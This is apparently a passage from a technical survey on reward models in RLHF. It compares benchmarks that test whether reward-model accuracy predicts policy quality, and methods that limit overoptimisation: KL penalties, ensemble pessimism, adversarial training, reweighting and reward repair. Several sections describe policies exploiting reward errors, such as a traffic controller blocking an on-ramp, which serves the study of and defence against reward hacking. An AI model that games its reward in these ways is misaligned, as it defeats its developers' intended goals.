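Training a policy with every candidate reward model would be expensive, so developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. Three benchmarks have tested whether this accuracy predicts how good a policy trained with the reward model will be.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones. The researchers scored 113 reward models on this test, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. Accuracy on the test was a good guide to best-of-n performance, with a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of scores.

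The benchmark score was a much poorer guide to training with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These came from a different line of models than the policy, though both lines descended from the same base model. Performance also dropped when a reward model had learned from different prompts than those used for PPO.

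A likely explanation is that PPO keeps moving the policy towards responses the reward model overrates, whereas best-of-16 sampling stays close to the original policy. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on those a particular policy will produce during training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a successful reward model and apply it to their own policy, rather than use the top-ranked model directly.

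In an earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to choose preferred responses, and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each model's choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the policies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap that corresponds to a 56% win rate for the best over the worst. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the 1178 of the model before DPO, although within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

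Accuracy on human comparisons predicted these results best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to the categories of prompts on which each reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models had almost no predictive value, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human results.

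With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many measures on the same nine policies, so the best measure probably looks better than it would on new policies. In this experiment, DPO trained the policy on a fixed set of responses, which gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model than PPO would have.

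*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify what a particular user wants. Each test pair contains two generally good responses, but only one meets the user's criteria. Human raters gave the rejected responses about 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for general quality and about 1.5 for meeting those criteria. The most accurate reward model got 75.9% right in its best category. The main test doesn't give reward models the user's history, so they can succeed only where the user's wishes overlap with what people generally like.

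Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the responses a policy gave when optimised against each one. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.92 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.93 for PPO, out of a maximum of 1. The benchmark may therefore help identify the best reward models, but these results are weak evidence that it can rank them all. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, and a language model judged its responses.

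| Study | Reward models | How they were used | Who or what judged the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Low overall |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | People | 0.77 (Pearson) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | A language model | 0.26 (Spearman) |
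| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | A language model | 0.37 (Spearman) |

### Limiting divergence and penalising uncertainty

The KL penalty is the usual protection against overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, a penalty let the policy reach a higher learned score but not a measurably higher gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. A KL limit can therefore stop a policy before its true reward falls, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

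Pessimism instead lowers the scores of responses whose reward estimates seem uncertain. A common method is to train several reward models, average their scores and subtract a penalty for disagreement. If three models score one response 3, 3 and 3, and another 6, 4 and −1, both average 3. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves the first at 3 and reduces the second to about 0.1.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between two reward models indicates a low gold score. Among ordinary responses from the initial policy, the correlation was only −0.05, so penalising disagreement would mostly add noise. Among unusual responses, which they had trained another policy to find, it was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign for unusual responses but a poor measure of quality for ordinary ones. It also can't reveal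 errors that all the reward models share, such as a bias towards longer responses learned from the same annotators. Bukharin and colleagues report that earlier methods using several reward models delayed the exploitation of errors but didn't prevent it.

Their own method finds faults by training a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. These responses included text without punctuation and answers with random words in the middle. The researchers add about 1,000 of them to the training data, labelled as worse than ordinary responses, then retrain the reward model and repeat the process for two rounds. With the retrained reward models, RLHF could run for three times as many steps before the policy showed signs of exploiting errors. No person checks the added labels, so some may be wrong.

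### New labels and reweighted old ones

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is:

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

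The rounds therefore add βd log k to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues projected this gain from their fitted curve and didn't test it experimentally. The projection can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because log k grows without limit. New labels also don't stop optimisation from favouring answers that the reward model overrates by chance, an effect they associate with α.

Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of the same benefit without new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce:

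weight = [π(y|x) · π(y′|x)] / [π_ref(y|x) · π_ref(y′|x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to produce one response and twice as likely to produce the other, the comparison gets a weight of 6. With enough data, the weighted fit becomes the best available for the current policy's responses. But if the current policy has moved far from the reference policy, a few comparisons can get very large weights and make the fit unreliable.

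The method alternates between retraining the reward model and training the policy, and applies the KL penalty relative to the latest policy instead of the original one. In a summarisation test judged by a gold reward model, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter policy, and from 80.5% to 89.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about 3 percentage points.

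The weights' contribution is less clear. To keep the weights from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. In a separate comparison, PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without any reweighting. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped PPO, but not enough to match the full method. Each of these ablation results came from a single run.

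### Repairing a reward with comparisons

A developer may already have a hand-written reward that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a reward and learn a correction to it:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

One of their tasks is to control automated cars so that traffic flows smoothly. A reward for average speed seems reasonable, but a policy optimised for it learns to block a motorway on-ramp, because the cars already on the motorway then go faster. The repair method works as follows:

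1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect examples of its behaviour and of a reference policy's behaviour.
3. Ask which behaviour is better in each pair.
4. Fit the correction g to all the answers so far, and return to step 1.

Comparing the two policies tests the reward on the behaviour it currently encourages. The loss in step 4 is the Bradley-Terry loss plus two penalties. One discourages changes to the rewards in pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. The other discourages changes to the reward of the better behaviour in pairs that the original ranks wrongly. The correction therefore mainly lowers the reward of the worse behaviour, such as blocking the ramp. The penalties weaken over time, so the method can still raise a reward that is too low.

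Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a simple grid world. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, in all four tasks. After two rounds of corrections, it was ahead in every task except traffic control, where it tied with a method that learned from scratch. When the researchers removed the two penalties, training became less stable and the policies got worse.

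They also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that choices are based on regret and free of error, and that the comparisons cover every possible pair of behaviours from the two policies. It doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best available.

The same approach might suit language models trained on rewards from a rule or program, with comparisons used to correct the cases where those rewards are wrong. But these experiments used control tasks and simulated comparisons based on a known true reward. Even in this setting, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the insulin policy worse, though the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved.
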